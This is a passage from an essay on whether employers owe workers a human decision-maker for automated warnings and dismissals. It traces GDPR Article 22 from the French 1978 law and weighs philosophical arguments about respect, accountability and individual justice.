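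Lack of warning has little to do with who decides. Lira went from "great" to terminated overnight, and a manager could have treated her the same way, since American employers can generally dismiss people without notice. A rule requiring some days' notice before an account closes would have protected her in either case, and software can follow such a rule more reliably than a busy supervisor. But notice does not always protect income. Foodinho gave couriers six days to respond but suspended them in the meantime.

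A company can also owe people a specific and true explanation, whoever makes the decision. Normandin lacked one, though if software rated him on lateness, Amazon presumably had a record of each late delivery and could have sent him the list. A supervisor acting on a general impression would have found that harder. Some drivers get reasons too vague to use. Tiran Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, quotes a Flex driver whose account Amazon closed because "the images you provided" fell short of its requirements. The driver could only guess that this meant the selfies Amazon asks drivers to take to prove their identity. Galassi's family received a clear reason, but it was false.

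The case for a human decision-maker is stronger at a hearing, because workers often have explanations that nobody planned for. When Lira got a nail in her tire, Amazon told her to abandon her route, and her rating dropped when she did. Forms and menus handle such explanations badly, as the missing entry for death shows. Bajgiran adds that a disabled or pregnant worker who needs an adjustment usually has to start a delicate conversation with the employer, and that this may be harder when the employer is, in practice, an app.

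But showing that workers need a hearing doesn't quite show that a human must conduct it. Software in 2020 could not have made much sense of Normandin's emails. A current language model could read them, look up his calls to support and check whether other drivers had reported the same gates, probably more thoroughly than a seasonal worker with a queue to clear. It would also need the power to reopen the account, which the call center staff described by Human Rights Watch mostly lacked. If people would still be dissatisfied with such a hearing, they object to something other than its quality.

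The cold message to Galassi's account is the clearest case where having a human decision-maker made no difference. A manager made the decision and an employee carried it out. Better wording would have removed the false accusation, but even an accurate and sympathetic message, sent automatically to a dead man's account, would have been a poor way for his family to hear from the company. They needed a person to tell them, and it hardly matters who or what closed the account.

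The remaining complaint, that there was no person to answer, is partly about power. The people around Diallo agreed with him, and giving any one of them a way to stop the process would have solved his problem without a person having to make the original decision. The complaint is also about responsibility. Flex drivers couldn't tell whether the names at the bottom of their emails belonged to real people. Bajgiran argues that people should investigate every termination that software recommends, examine the circumstances behind the data, and remain legally accountable for the result along with their company.

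Someone can be accountable for a decision without having investigated it. Amazon could name a manager who is responsible for the rating system and every closure but reviews none of them. Normandin would then know whom to blame or sue, and he might well win. He would still have lost his work without anyone considering his deliveries, and better notices, reasons and appeals would not change that unless a person was required to look at those deliveries.

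## Why did European law create a right to a human decision?

Europe's right to a human decision began with a French scandal over government files. In 1974 a news report revealed that officials planned a project called SAFARI, which would link all the files the state held on each citizen through a single identifying number. The prime minister forbade any further linking of files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards. The resulting law of January 1978 barred some decisions by computer alone, which the early German data protection laws had not attempted. EU legislators adapted the French ban for a directive in 1995 and rewrote it as Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

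People now often defend Article 22 as a protection of human dignity, but its drafters mostly gave other reasons, which support somewhat different rules.

### The French ban of 1978

The Commission informatique et libertés (1975), which consulted the main unions and the employers' association, found few actual abuses. For instance, private agencies already offered to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use automated files. The commission therefore wrote mostly about abuses that might happen later.

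It found the computer's reputation for never making mistakes worrying. A computer can catch contradictions in its data, but it cannot be surprised, so it will accept false data and bad reasoning that look logically correct. Its results will still carry authority, and the people who used it will generally have an interest in invoking that authority, as Marta's supervisor could by pointing at the log.

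The commission also held that machines would never grasp some nuances of feeling and morality. An official could properly use a computer to prepare a decision if he then exercised his own judgment, but relying on it entirely to assess human situations would be an abdication of his responsibility. This comes close to the modern argument from dignity, except that the fault is the official's neglect of his duty rather than an insult to the person he is judging. The commission thought that files applying precise general rules to objective facts, such as payroll files, might pose no threat to anyone's freedom. Marta's points fall between these two cases, because the software only subtracts one time from another but the result is a judgment on her conduct.

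The commission worried most about power. Computers were expensive, so the state and large companies had most of them, and the commission saw heavier social control and more unequal relations as the main dangers. It imagined employees being told, after a computer study, that their plant had to close, and asked whether they would feel entirely free. Even the manager in charge might lose power to the specialists who built the model, since he usually couldn't analyze it and had only his common sense to challenge it with. The commission wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" computers produced, so it asked organizations to keep the data and the reasoning for others to check.

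The French government's bill of August 1976 banned automated decisions only in courts and public administration. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, describes how Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and barred judges from using software even to support a decision. Parliament also narrowed the ban to processing that defined someone's profile or personality. A parliamentary report of 1977 gave reasons. Its author had American "crime coefficients" in mind and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", but admitted that human decisions can be "fallible" too. He also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

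Section 2 of *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) barred any public or private decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" that rested solely on automatic processing of data describing the person's profile or personality. Section 3 gave everyone the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind a result used against them.

The ban had no exceptions for private employers. It applied even if a worker consented or never complained. However, a count of late arrivals appraises Marta's conduct but hardly describes her personality, so the warehouse could have argued that the law did not cover her warning. A trained model that scored her "attendance risk" would have been a clearer breach. Unlawfully recording personal data could lead to up to five years in prison, but the Act did not list a breach of Section 2 as an offense.

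### The directive of 1995

According to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022), France insisted that the EU's data protection directive include a similar rule. The European Commission's 1990 draft kept most of the French wording but turned the ban into a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Commission explained that people can no longer influence a decision when powerful institutions hold extensive profiles of them and decide from this "data shadow" alone. On this account, Marta's complaint is that the warehouse reached its conclusion without her, and it would not help her if a manager who never spoke to her signed the warning.

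The draft had no exceptions. The European Parliament proposed some, including one for consent, and also proposed a right to challenge the information and arguments used. In 1992 the Commission accepted exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorized by law, but rejected one for consent. It also gave a new reason for the rule, predicting that as software grew more sophisticated, its results would have an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

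That worry doesn't fit the rule very well. The rule covered only decisions based solely on software, but a person can defer to software only if they are involved in the decision. A supervisor who approves thirty warnings in a morning is doing what the Commission feared, but the rule covers his decisions only if a court treats his approval as no involvement at all. The French ban on decision support for judges addressed the danger much more directly.

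The final text, Article 15 of the directive, covered decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or conduct. Marta's warning would probably qualify. A company could still automate decisions about entering into or performing a contract if it granted the person's request or protected their interests in another way, such as letting them give their point of view. It therefore owed protection only to applicants whom the software rejected, and Article 15 did not expressly require a human to listen to them.

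Member states had to write the rule into their own laws, and they read it differently. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland prohibited such decisions, the UK gave people a right to object, and Italy prohibited some and let people object to others. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a privacy think tank, found that authorities scarcely enforced the rule before the GDPR, so few people would have noticed the difference.

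### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a stricter version of the GDPR, under which profiling with significant effects could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment and an explanation. The final compromise kept "solely" and dropped "predominantly".

Paragraph 1 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal and deactivation are clear examples. Rejecting a job application may not change anyone's legal position, but recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives e-recruiting without any human intervention as an example of a significant effect. Recitals do not bind courts, but judges use them to interpret a law's purpose. Judges have also had to decide what "solely" means. *Between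 Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that several processes at the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola, including deactivating drivers suspected of fraud, were automated decisions.

Article 22 omits the directive's condition that the processing must evaluate personal aspects of someone, and lawyers disagree about whether that condition is still implied. The system that ended Ibrahim Diallo's contract only registered that a date had passed, without evaluating him. In Europe, Article 22 would cover a case like his if the condition no longer applies, but probably not otherwise. Djeffal notes that leaving the condition out makes the article a general rule about automated decisions, not just one about profiling. That reading follows the text more closely, and it protects workers against simple programs as well as sophisticated ones.

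Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception matters most in hiring. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with 500 would have a weaker case, because a recruiter could read them all in a few days. It would be harder still to show that automating Marta's warning was necessary, since her supervisor could look at her record. The consent exception, which the Commission had rejected in the 1990s, is of doubtful use to employers. The same authorities think workers can rarely refuse their employer freely, and an applicant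 who must consent or give up on the job isn't much freer.

Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on a contract or consent must offer safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The legislators listed human intervention separately from the chance to be heard, so a comment form that only software reads doesn't satisfy the paragraph. This is the best evidence in the text that they wanted a person involved as well as a hearing.

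Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision, but paragraph 3 does not, and scholars have argued about whether people have a right to one. Djeffal thinks a fixed list of rights is the wrong approach. For example, explaining a system that detects tax fraud could help people evade detection, and independent oversight might protect people better. He reads Article 22 as a duty to take people's rights and interests into account when designing the system. On that reading, the warehouse should have asked whether the badge reader recorded when people actually arrived before sending any warnings. This would have helped Marta more than a reviewer who trusted the log, though it depends on someone checking that companies do it.

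Paragraph 4 restricts the exceptions for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A company may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case it must have safeguards in place. Attendance software that counts sick days could easily break this rule.

### Was dignity the reason?

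None of the passages that Djeffal quotes from the rule's drafters mentions dignity. Section 1 of the French Act comes closer, since it forbids data processing that infringes "human identity" (*identité humaine*). But the same sentence also protects human rights, privacy and liberties, and it covers all data processing, not just decisions. Thouvenin and colleagues call the purposes of Article 22 "opaque" because neither the articles nor the recitals state them. Huq makes a similar complaint about every jurisdiction that has adopted such a right.

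Two scholars who have studied the history give dignity more weight. Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, sees people's loss of influence over decisions as the central concern, but connects it to dignity because people, rather than the data held about them, should have the main part in defining who they are. Meg Leta Jones's *The right to a human in the loop* (2017) argues that European law gave people a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. Jones may well be right about the two legal cultures, though the drafters rarely explained the rule that way.

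The usual dignity argument is that nobody should become a mere object of a machine's decision. The idea comes from German constitutional law, where the jurist Günter Dürig argued in the 1950s that treating a person as a mere object violates human dignity. Thouvenin and colleagues call this the "object formula" and reject it as a basis for Article 22. Like Huq, they argue that no decision is purely a machine's. They hold that dignity requires that nobody treat a person as an object, which humans can do too. They add that if the formula did apply, it would support letting people choose between a human and a machine, because someone who chooses is acting as a subject.

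The point about human beings is the strongest. A supervisor who approves thirty warnings without opening them treats thirty people as objects, and Article 22 applies to him only if his approval doesn't count as human involvement. But this doesn't quite defeat the dignity reading. Someone could hold that a human decision-maker might treat Marta as a person but software never can, and that the law is right to rule out the case where respect is impossible. That claim needs a philosophical defense, which the drafters did not provide. The point about choice assumes that people are free to choose, and many workers aren't.

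On other readings, the right responds to error, opacity or loss of influence. The drafters were clearly concerned about error, since recital 71 says companies should use sound statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. Thouvenin and colleagues object that automated decisions are no longer generally worse than human ones, and that better data, liability and anti-discrimination law would deal with the bad ones more directly. If they are right, accuracy is a reason to regulate particular systems but no longer explains why a person should be involved. Opacity doesn't explain this well either, because supervisors can be opaque too. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and the logic involved, and software can at least in principle be inspected.

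Loss of influence is the reason best supported by the documents. The Commission gave it in 1990, and it explains the rights to express a view and to contest the decision. It also appears in the updated version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". If influence is what matters, Marta needs a hearing that can change the outcome. It is less clear from this reason alone that a human must conduct the hearing, though Article 22 requires it.

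Dignity is more firmly established in the surrounding law. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, including in recruitment and dismissal, and lets unions and employers do so through collective agreements. Those rules must include measures to safeguard workers' "human dignity", with particular regard to transparency and workplace monitoring. Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009, declares human dignity inviolable. Article 31 gives workers a right to working conditions that respect their dignity, and Article 30 protects them against unjustified dismissal.

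Judges can use these provisions to interpret Article 22 today, but none of them mentions a human decision-maker. A dismissal can be justified or unjustified whether a manager or software decides on it. Article 31 might support a ban on dismissal by software, but only if one already believes such a dismissal is undignified.

### Prohibition or right?

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, or only gives people a right they must invoke. Most scholars read it as a prohibition. Their best argument was that if Article 22 were only a right to object, the exception for explicit consent would have no purpose, because a person happy with an automated decision could just not object.

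Thouvenin and colleagues took the minority view that Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right they can invoke, rather than banning automated decisions. The article refers to a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on people's rights. Other articles require companies to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22(1), which would be odd if the law banned them. They relied most on the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which permits nearly all uses of AI, including in recruitment. This argument is less convincing, because an employer may still break the law by letting a lawfully sold ranking tool reject applicants without human review.

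In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice settled most of the dispute in its first case on Article 22, which concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It ruled that the article is a prohibition in principle and applies without anyone having to invoke it. The article is therefore no longer well described as an opt-out, as Huq and others had called it. The prohibition has exceptions, and people keep a right to review under those for contract and consent. The wording may still change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the "right" with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The UK had by then replaced its own version with a more permissive one.

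The difference matters most to people who are afraid to complain. If Article 22 were only a right, the warehouse could lawfully send automatic warnings to everyone and stop only for workers who objected, which Marta might not dare to do. Djeffal points out that companies might be tempted to break such a rule, hoping that few people would invoke it.

Under a prohibition, the warehouse must have a lawful exception before it sends the first warning. A data protection authority can fine it even if no worker has complained and the warnings did no harm. The prohibition disadvantages workers who would prefer the software. They could give explicit consent, but authorities may doubt that it was freely given.

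But a prohibition doesn't always help timid workers. If the warehouse can show that its automatic warnings are necessary for the employment contract, it only has to make a human reviewer available, and Marta must again decide whether to risk asking for one.

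## Does respect require a person to bear the weight of the decision?

If the facts, the rule and the reasons behind Marta's warning are all sound, anyone who still objects that no person made the decision has to explain what Marta lacks as a result.

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), would say that nobody has borne the moral weight of the decision. She wrote about judges, doctors and citizens, so applying her argument to warehouse work requires an extra step.

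### The argument, step by step

Susienka starts from recognition respect, a term she takes from Stephen Darwall. It means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. Darwall contrasted it with the esteem that people earn by their merits, so a supervisor can think Marta a poor timekeeper, and tell her so, while showing her full recognition respect. Extended to work, the argument runs as follows:

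1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect, whatever they have done.
2. When a decision will greatly affect someone's life, respecting her requires a person who understands what it will mean for her, takes responsibility for it and tells her about it.
3. Software cannot do this, and neither does a person who merely passes on what the software concluded.
4. So if software makes such a decision and no person takes it up, the people in charge have failed to respect her, even if the decision is correct.
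5. Employers owe their workers this respect, and some decisions about work are serious enough to call for it.
6. So a person must make those decisions.

Susienka argues for the first four steps but not for the fifth. Even for judges and doctors, she claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to settle which ones. (She lists Huq among the advocates of such a right, although he argued against it.)

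Most of the controversy is about step 2. Susienka's examples are a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. In both, she thinks, the person deserves someone who appreciates the stakes for that particular life. Accountability matters when something has gone wrong and people need someone to blame, but Susienka thinks something is missing even when the sentence is right and nobody deserves blame. This is a strong form of the dignity argument, because better data, clearer reasons and a working appeal would not answer it.

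It is less clear what bearing the weight consists of. Susienka describes it partly as a feeling, and says that a life-changing decision about another person should not leave us cold. Taken literally, this would make respect for Marta depend on her supervisor's emotions. But a judge who has passed sentence for thirty years may feel little and still read every file with care, and that judge shows more respect than a supervisor who feels sick about a warning he hasn't checked. So the premise is more plausible if it concerns attention and responsibility, meaning that someone considers what the decision will do to Marta, could refuse to make it, and takes responsibility for it afterwards.

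Why couldn't software do that? Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she says they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. She cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it. Marta's supervisor probably knows what losing a job would be like. (Susienka also objects that statistical software judges people as members of groups, which is a separate argument and doesn't apply to a program that counts to six.)

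Susienka also argues that even if AI systems acquired these capacities, they would still lack the obligations that people have to one another. This argument is stronger, but it may also count against some human decision-makers. Suppose the warehouse brings in an outside consultant to dismiss people. The consultant is as human and vulnerable as Marta but has no history with her and will never see her again. If the relationship is what matters, the consultant is not much better than the software.

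### What the person who hands over the decision loses

Susienka argues that handing over serious decisions also degrades the people who do it, because they stop exercising their moral capacities. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decay when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility". She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence in person has to confront that question. A supervisor who had to give out thirty final warnings face to face after a week of heavy deliveries might begin to question whether the rule was fair or the badge reader accurate.

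Bhargava and Assadi (2024), in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, make a related argument about job interviews. They accept, for the sake of argument, that algorithms predict performance better than interviewers do, and ask what an employer would lose by giving up interviews. Their answer uses T. M. Scanlon's account of why people value making choices:

- Choosing can have instrumental value, because it makes a good result more likely. Interviews do badly here.
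- It can have representative value, because the result means something different when a particular person chose it. A gift that someone picked for their partner is an example, even if the partner would have picked better.
- It can have symbolic value, because being allowed to choose marks someone as a competent adult. An adult whose bedtime a sleep specialist dictated would find it demeaning, however good the advice.

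Interviewing keeps the last two kinds of value, since the people in a workplace choose whom they will work with. Bhargava and Assadi admit that this counts for less where staff don't expect a say in hiring, and that for jobs such as airline pilot, employers may have to use the better predictor. They also think that deferring to an outside head-hunter gives up the same value as deferring to an algorithm.

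These are reasons for an organization to keep people involved, but they don't give Marta a right to a human decision, because such a right would have to rest on what she is denied. If her supervisor's moral judgment weakens, that is a loss to him and perhaps to society, but it would be strange for her to demand a human decision for the sake of his character. He may also be glad to be rid of the task. Scanlon himself notes that people sometimes want an outcome not to depend on their choice, for instance when a friend is up for a job. Dewey's point fits citizens better than supervisors, because citizens share responsibility for their laws, whereas Marta's supervisor may have had no say in the points system.

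### Reciprocity between people who judge one another

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. He thinks accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosis, but that something would be lost if a robot judge passed sentence, even if its sentences were less biased, because a machine does not share in human solidarity and cannot answer for its decision as a human judge can.

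He develops the idea in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, which is about judges in appeal courts. He argues that the rule of law mainly serves to respect people's "rational autonomy", their capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on them. A human judge can honor that capacity by explaining the decision, answering for it, and entering into a reciprocal relationship with the people in court.

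Tasioulas sets four tests for an explanation. It must exist, the person must be able to follow it, it must justify the decision, and it must be what actually produced the decision. Software can fail the third test while getting the right answers, as when an image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Software fails the fourth test if one system decides and another then composes persuasive reasons, which Tasioulas calls "fool's gold". A language model would do this if it wrote Marta a considerate letter to accompany an unexplained risk score. But her original points system passes every test, since she was late six times, the rule sets the warning at six, and that is why she got it. The lack of an adequate explanation is therefore a good objection to some software but not to software as such.

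Tasioulas accepts that simple rule-based systems might overcome this problem, but argues that they still can't answer for what they decide. A judge commits to following the law, to applying it faithfully, and to this particular decision as the one the law requires. Because she makes these commitments, which software does not, the people in court can hold her to them. Even someone who loses and thinks the judge was wrong may value this, which is part of why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose.

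A further argument appeals to reciprocity. A judge and a defendant both use their reason to work out what the same law requires of them, and at trial each gives the other reasons. In *Q&A with John Tasioulas, AI2050 Senior Fellow*, published by Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, Tasioulas speaks of the "reciprocity and solidarity" possible when one human judges another. He adds that he means a right to have a human make the initial decision, not a right to appeal a machine's decision.

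Some of this carries over to the warehouse. Marta and her supervisor can exchange reasons, and he can admit that she has a point. Like Marta, and perhaps unlike the owner, he also depends on wages he could lose. But the company wrote the rule, can rewrite it, and is judging a dispute to which it is a party. The nearest thing to a law that binds both sides is a disciplinary code negotiated with a union. Where the company made the rules alone, there was little reciprocity to begin with, so using software removes little. Tasioulas accepts that even in court, reciprocity may lose its value if the law is grossly unjust.

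### Do employers owe workers this respect?

Susienka's argument is strongest where an identifiable person already has duties to the person the decision affects, as a doctor has to a patient. Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, argue that employers and workers have a genuine relationship too. Employment meets the test they take from the philosopher James Rachels, who held that each kind of social relationship has its own patterns of behavior and its own norms about what people should share. They also appeal to the theory that companies have obligations to everyone they affect, not only to shareholders. Almost 200 American chief executives endorsed that view in 2019, in a statement that mentioned dignity and respect.

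This shows that a relationship exists, but not that it involves care. Police officers and suspects also have norms for dealing with each other, and signing a decision requires very little of a chief executive. Fritts and Cabrera concede that relations at work are often adversarial, and quote an Amazon warehouse worker who described himself as a cog in the system. They reply that even a bad relationship is worth protecting from further damage, which is true but is much less than a doctor's duty to a patient.

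A better way to extend the argument is to drop the requirement of care. Judges don't care for defendants as doctors care for patients, and Susienka describes a judge's duties as duties of justice and respect. Judges and employers both have roles that give them power to seriously harm people who can't easily escape it. Her example of the patient whose treatment nobody will pay for also supports dropping the requirement, because an insurer's relationship with a patient is often commercial. If a person must bear the weight of a decision to refuse coverage, the warehouse can't excuse itself by saying that its relationship with Marta is only business.

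Someone in the company then has to bear the weight of the decision, since a company has no mind and cannot appreciate what a dismissal means. Marta's supervisor is the obvious person, because he directs her work and knows her. A personnel officer could do it after learning about her case, but an executive who approved the software and never heard of her could not.

Platform workers are harder to fit into this account because many have no supervisor. Stephen Normandin, the Amazon driver in Phoenix, dealt with a series of names at the bottom of emails. It makes more sense to say that whoever has the power to end someone's livelihood must give a particular person the job of facing that decision. Concluding that nobody owed Normandin a duty because nobody had the right kind of relationship with him would reward companies for arranging matters so that no one is responsible. This approach bases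 the duty on power, whereas Susienka mostly bases it on an existing relationship between two people. The amendment is in the spirit of her argument, which would otherwise miss many of the workers whom software affects most.

It is also unclear how much has to be at stake. Susienka's abstract singles out interests in life and liberty, and her conclusion mentions liberty, health and relationships, but neither list includes work. Losing a job can damage those interests, especially in the United States, where health insurance often comes with the job. Neddra Lira stopped paying her mortgage after Amazon closed her account. A student who delivers a few meals a week might lose only spending money, and a company can't always tell how much a worker stands to lose.

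Susienka's remark about decisions that should not leave us cold suggests a rough test, which is whether making the decision would trouble a decent person. Dismissing someone who depends on the wages would, and so, probably, would issuing a warning that leaves her one late arrival from dismissal. Moving her shift by an hour need not trouble anyone. Rejecting one applicant among 500 also seems not to require it, since a recruiter who dwelt on what each rejection meant could not get through them all, and few applicants would expect it.

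Not everyone agrees on whether applicants are owed a human decision. Tasioulas asks whether ranking résumés automatically is disrespectful to applicants in general, but doesn't answer. Fritts and Cabrera imagine a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While waiting her turn, she learns that the judges are going home and that an algorithm will assess a film of her dancing, along with millions of other data points. They think that even if she gets the job, the victory may feel hollow because nobody was moved by her. The example is persuasive partly because ballet, unlike packing orders, is meant to move people. Fritts and Cabrera call this a difference of degree. They suggest that employers might use algorithms only for screening, but the employer with 500 applications rejects 460 people at that stage. If applicants as such have a claim to a human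 decision, this compromise denies it to nearly all of them.

### The manager who applies a fixed rule

Suppose the supervisor has to apply the points rule by hand, like the clerk with the pencil, and sign the warnings himself. He doesn't seem to bear any of the decision's weight, and if he doesn't, Marta gains nothing from having a human decide.

Tasioulas has the best reply. He criticizes Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book on inconsistency in human judgment, for assuming that the dignity of a human decision lies in the freedom to depart from rules. Even a person who follows a rule commits himself to it, which software doesn't do. If the supervisor signs, he has chosen to, because he could refuse or protest to his own manager. He could also tell Marta that he thinks the rule is too harsh and will argue for changing it.

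This defends the supervisor who thinks about what he is signing, but not one who signs without thinking. Susienka's argument counts as strongly against the unthinking supervisor as against the software, and her supporters should accept that. She warns against turning moments of great moral importance into bureaucratic routine, which offices were doing long before computers. But the argument then fits awkwardly with laws aimed only at automated decisions. A law consistent with it would also cover automatic penalties that people apply by hand, perhaps by giving every supervisor the power to withhold one.

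In reply to critics who say that he compares software with ideal judges, Tasioulas concedes that real judges often fall short, but argues that human judgment always contains the possibility of explanation, answerability and reciprocity, and so gives people something to hope for. That hope is worth a lot to Marta if she can go to the supervisor's office and persuade him not to sign the warning, but very little if he has neither the power nor the inclination to reconsider. She would have the same hope under software if she could take the warning to someone able to cancel it.

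### Answering for the system instead of the decision

Perhaps the operations manager bears the weight, since he chose the number six, approved the software, and is willing to answer for every warning it sends. Tasioulas agrees that such people are responsible and that there need be no gap in responsibility, but he thinks their responsibility is of a different kind. The manager answers diffusely to everyone the system affects, often for results he didn't foresee, whereas a judge answers to a particular defendant for a particular sentence.

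The reply is stronger for some software than for others. A manager who installs a trained model may have no idea whom it will flag, so he has hardly decided anything about Marta, whereas one who sets a points rule knows exactly what will happen to anyone who reaches six, though not their names. Legislators who fix a mandatory sentence also know the outcome but not the names, yet most people would still want a judge in the courtroom, partly because the judge establishes the facts and hears the defendant. In the version of Marta's case where the facts are right and she can contest them, the only remaining objection is that nobody with power over the outcome thought about her before she was warned. Susienka considers that a wrong. A defender of software can reply that it only describes how the warning came about, and no further argument from either side seems likely to persuade the other.

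A rival account of respect makes the defender's position easier to hold. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse*, a chapter on algorithms and autonomy, discusses teachers who lost their jobs because of their scores in an evaluation system called IMPACT. The chapter also draws on Kant, but it locates the wrong in the system. Firing a teacher can be justified despite the harm to her, but it wrongs her if it is based on a system she could not reasonably endorse, even if the system's errors fall evenly on everyone. On this view, Marta has no complaint if a reasonable worker could accept the warehouse's rule.

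A principal might agonize over firing a teacher and tell her in person, but rely on a score that is mostly noise. He would have borne the weight of the decision and still wronged her. So a human decision-maker isn't enough for respect, and someone who starts from Kant need not think one is necessary either. Susienka can answer that workers deserve both a system they could endorse and a person who takes up the decision. The rival account doesn't rule that out, but the appeal to equal worth supports her conclusion only with the further claim that a person must bear the weight of the decision.

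### The contemptuous boss

Some human decision-makers despise the people they judge. Fritts and Cabrera imagine their dancer performing for human judges instead, each of whom has recently had a bad experience with someone who looked vaguely like her. The capacity that lets judges be moved by a performance also lets them be prejudiced against the performer.

Susienka's defenders can say that respect requires a human decision-maker but that having one doesn't guarantee it, and that the argument also condemns contempt. They can add that Marta can confront and blame a person who treats her with contempt. This would be little comfort to her. Software can neither respect nor despise Marta, so she has good reason to prefer it to a contemptuous human decision-maker.

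Susienka accepts something close to this. She says that people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment might prefer an AI to decide, and that she doesn't mean to stop them. If respect is something Marta can claim, she can presumably also waive it, so an argument based on respect favors a right that lets her choose. The Institute for Ethics in AI similarly suggests that an opt-out, or a challenge before another human being, can reaffirm the standing of people judged by machines. But Marta can't waive the harm to people who hand over their decisions. If that harm is serious enough to justify a rule, it supports keeping software out whatever she prefers.

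### What the argument would require of an employer

Susienka asks for someone who both makes the decision and communicates it. She rules out the cheapest option for an employer, a human messenger, because a person who reports an AI's conclusion without endorsing it has taken no responsibility. A messenger can still do good, as Sebastian Galassi's family would probably agree, as long as nobody pretends the messenger made the decision.

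Naming a person who answers for the system seems enough for decisions below the threshold, such as allocating shifts. It isn't enough for dismissal on Susienka and Tasioulas's view, because that person need never consider the worker's case.

So if the argument succeeds, it supports a human decision for dismissals and for closing the account of someone who depends on the income. The badge reader can still log arrivals, and the program can count them and propose a penalty, since respect doesn't require a person to do the counting. But a person who is free to reject the penalty must learn enough about Marta to understand what dismissal will do to her, decide before it takes effect, and tell her. Susienka doubts that adding a person with the power to override software would usually achieve this. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns of "moral crumple zones", people whose main function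 is to take the blame for a system they only partly control.

The timing of human review matters more for some penalties than for others. If a supervisor reconsiders Marta's warning the next morning and can cancel it, she has lost almost nothing from the delay. Normandin went 26 days without income from Flex while he waited for his appeal to end, and by then even a careful reviewer could not have undone the harm.

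Tasioulas would weigh respect against accuracy and cost case by case, and Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option available. Having a supervisor decide a dismissal takes little time, perhaps an hour, but the larger drawback is error. Bhargava and Assadi cite research showing that people who follow an algorithm's advice only some of the time get worse results overall than people who follow it consistently, so a supervisor with real freedom to refuse will sometimes refuse wrongly. If he spares Marta when he shouldn't, the harm falls mostly on the company. If a recruiter overrules the software to favor a weaker applicant, a better applicant loses the job. A supervisor who spares only his friends is unfair to everyone else on the shift, and they might reasonably prefer to have the software decide.

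## Can only a human judge someone as an individual?

Susienka thinks a decision can fail to respect someone even when it is correct. A different argument from dignity concerns decisions that don't fit the person they affect. Because a trained model sorts people by patterns in what other people have done, critics infer that it misses whatever is particular to the person being judged, and that only a human can make up for that.

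The idea that people should be judged as individuals is much older than computers. Aristotle wanted judges to treat like cases alike, but he also thought that nobody can "pronounce rightly in general terms" about some things, including human behavior. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the demand to assess each person on their own circumstances "particularized justice", and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms conflict with this commitment because their authority comes from facts about populations, whereas courts have traditionally drawn theirs from carefully evaluating the person in front of them.

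Taken literally, individual justice would rule out many human decisions as well as software. A model gives the same result to any two workers who share the facts its developers chose, however many they chose. A clerk applying the points rule does the same, and a supervisor who thinks "people with this record don't improve" is also generalizing from other people. Nobody can decide anything about a stranger without generalizing. A more reasonable demand is that someone should check whether the generalization fits the worker.

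### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn that demand into a legal claim. Under their proposal, a decision-maker about to harm someone may not presume that a rule learned from data suits that person. It must first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and it must take more care when the decision could do more harm. Cen and Raghavan ask how much relevant information the rule uses about the person, how uncertain its conclusion remains, and how bad the consequences would be.

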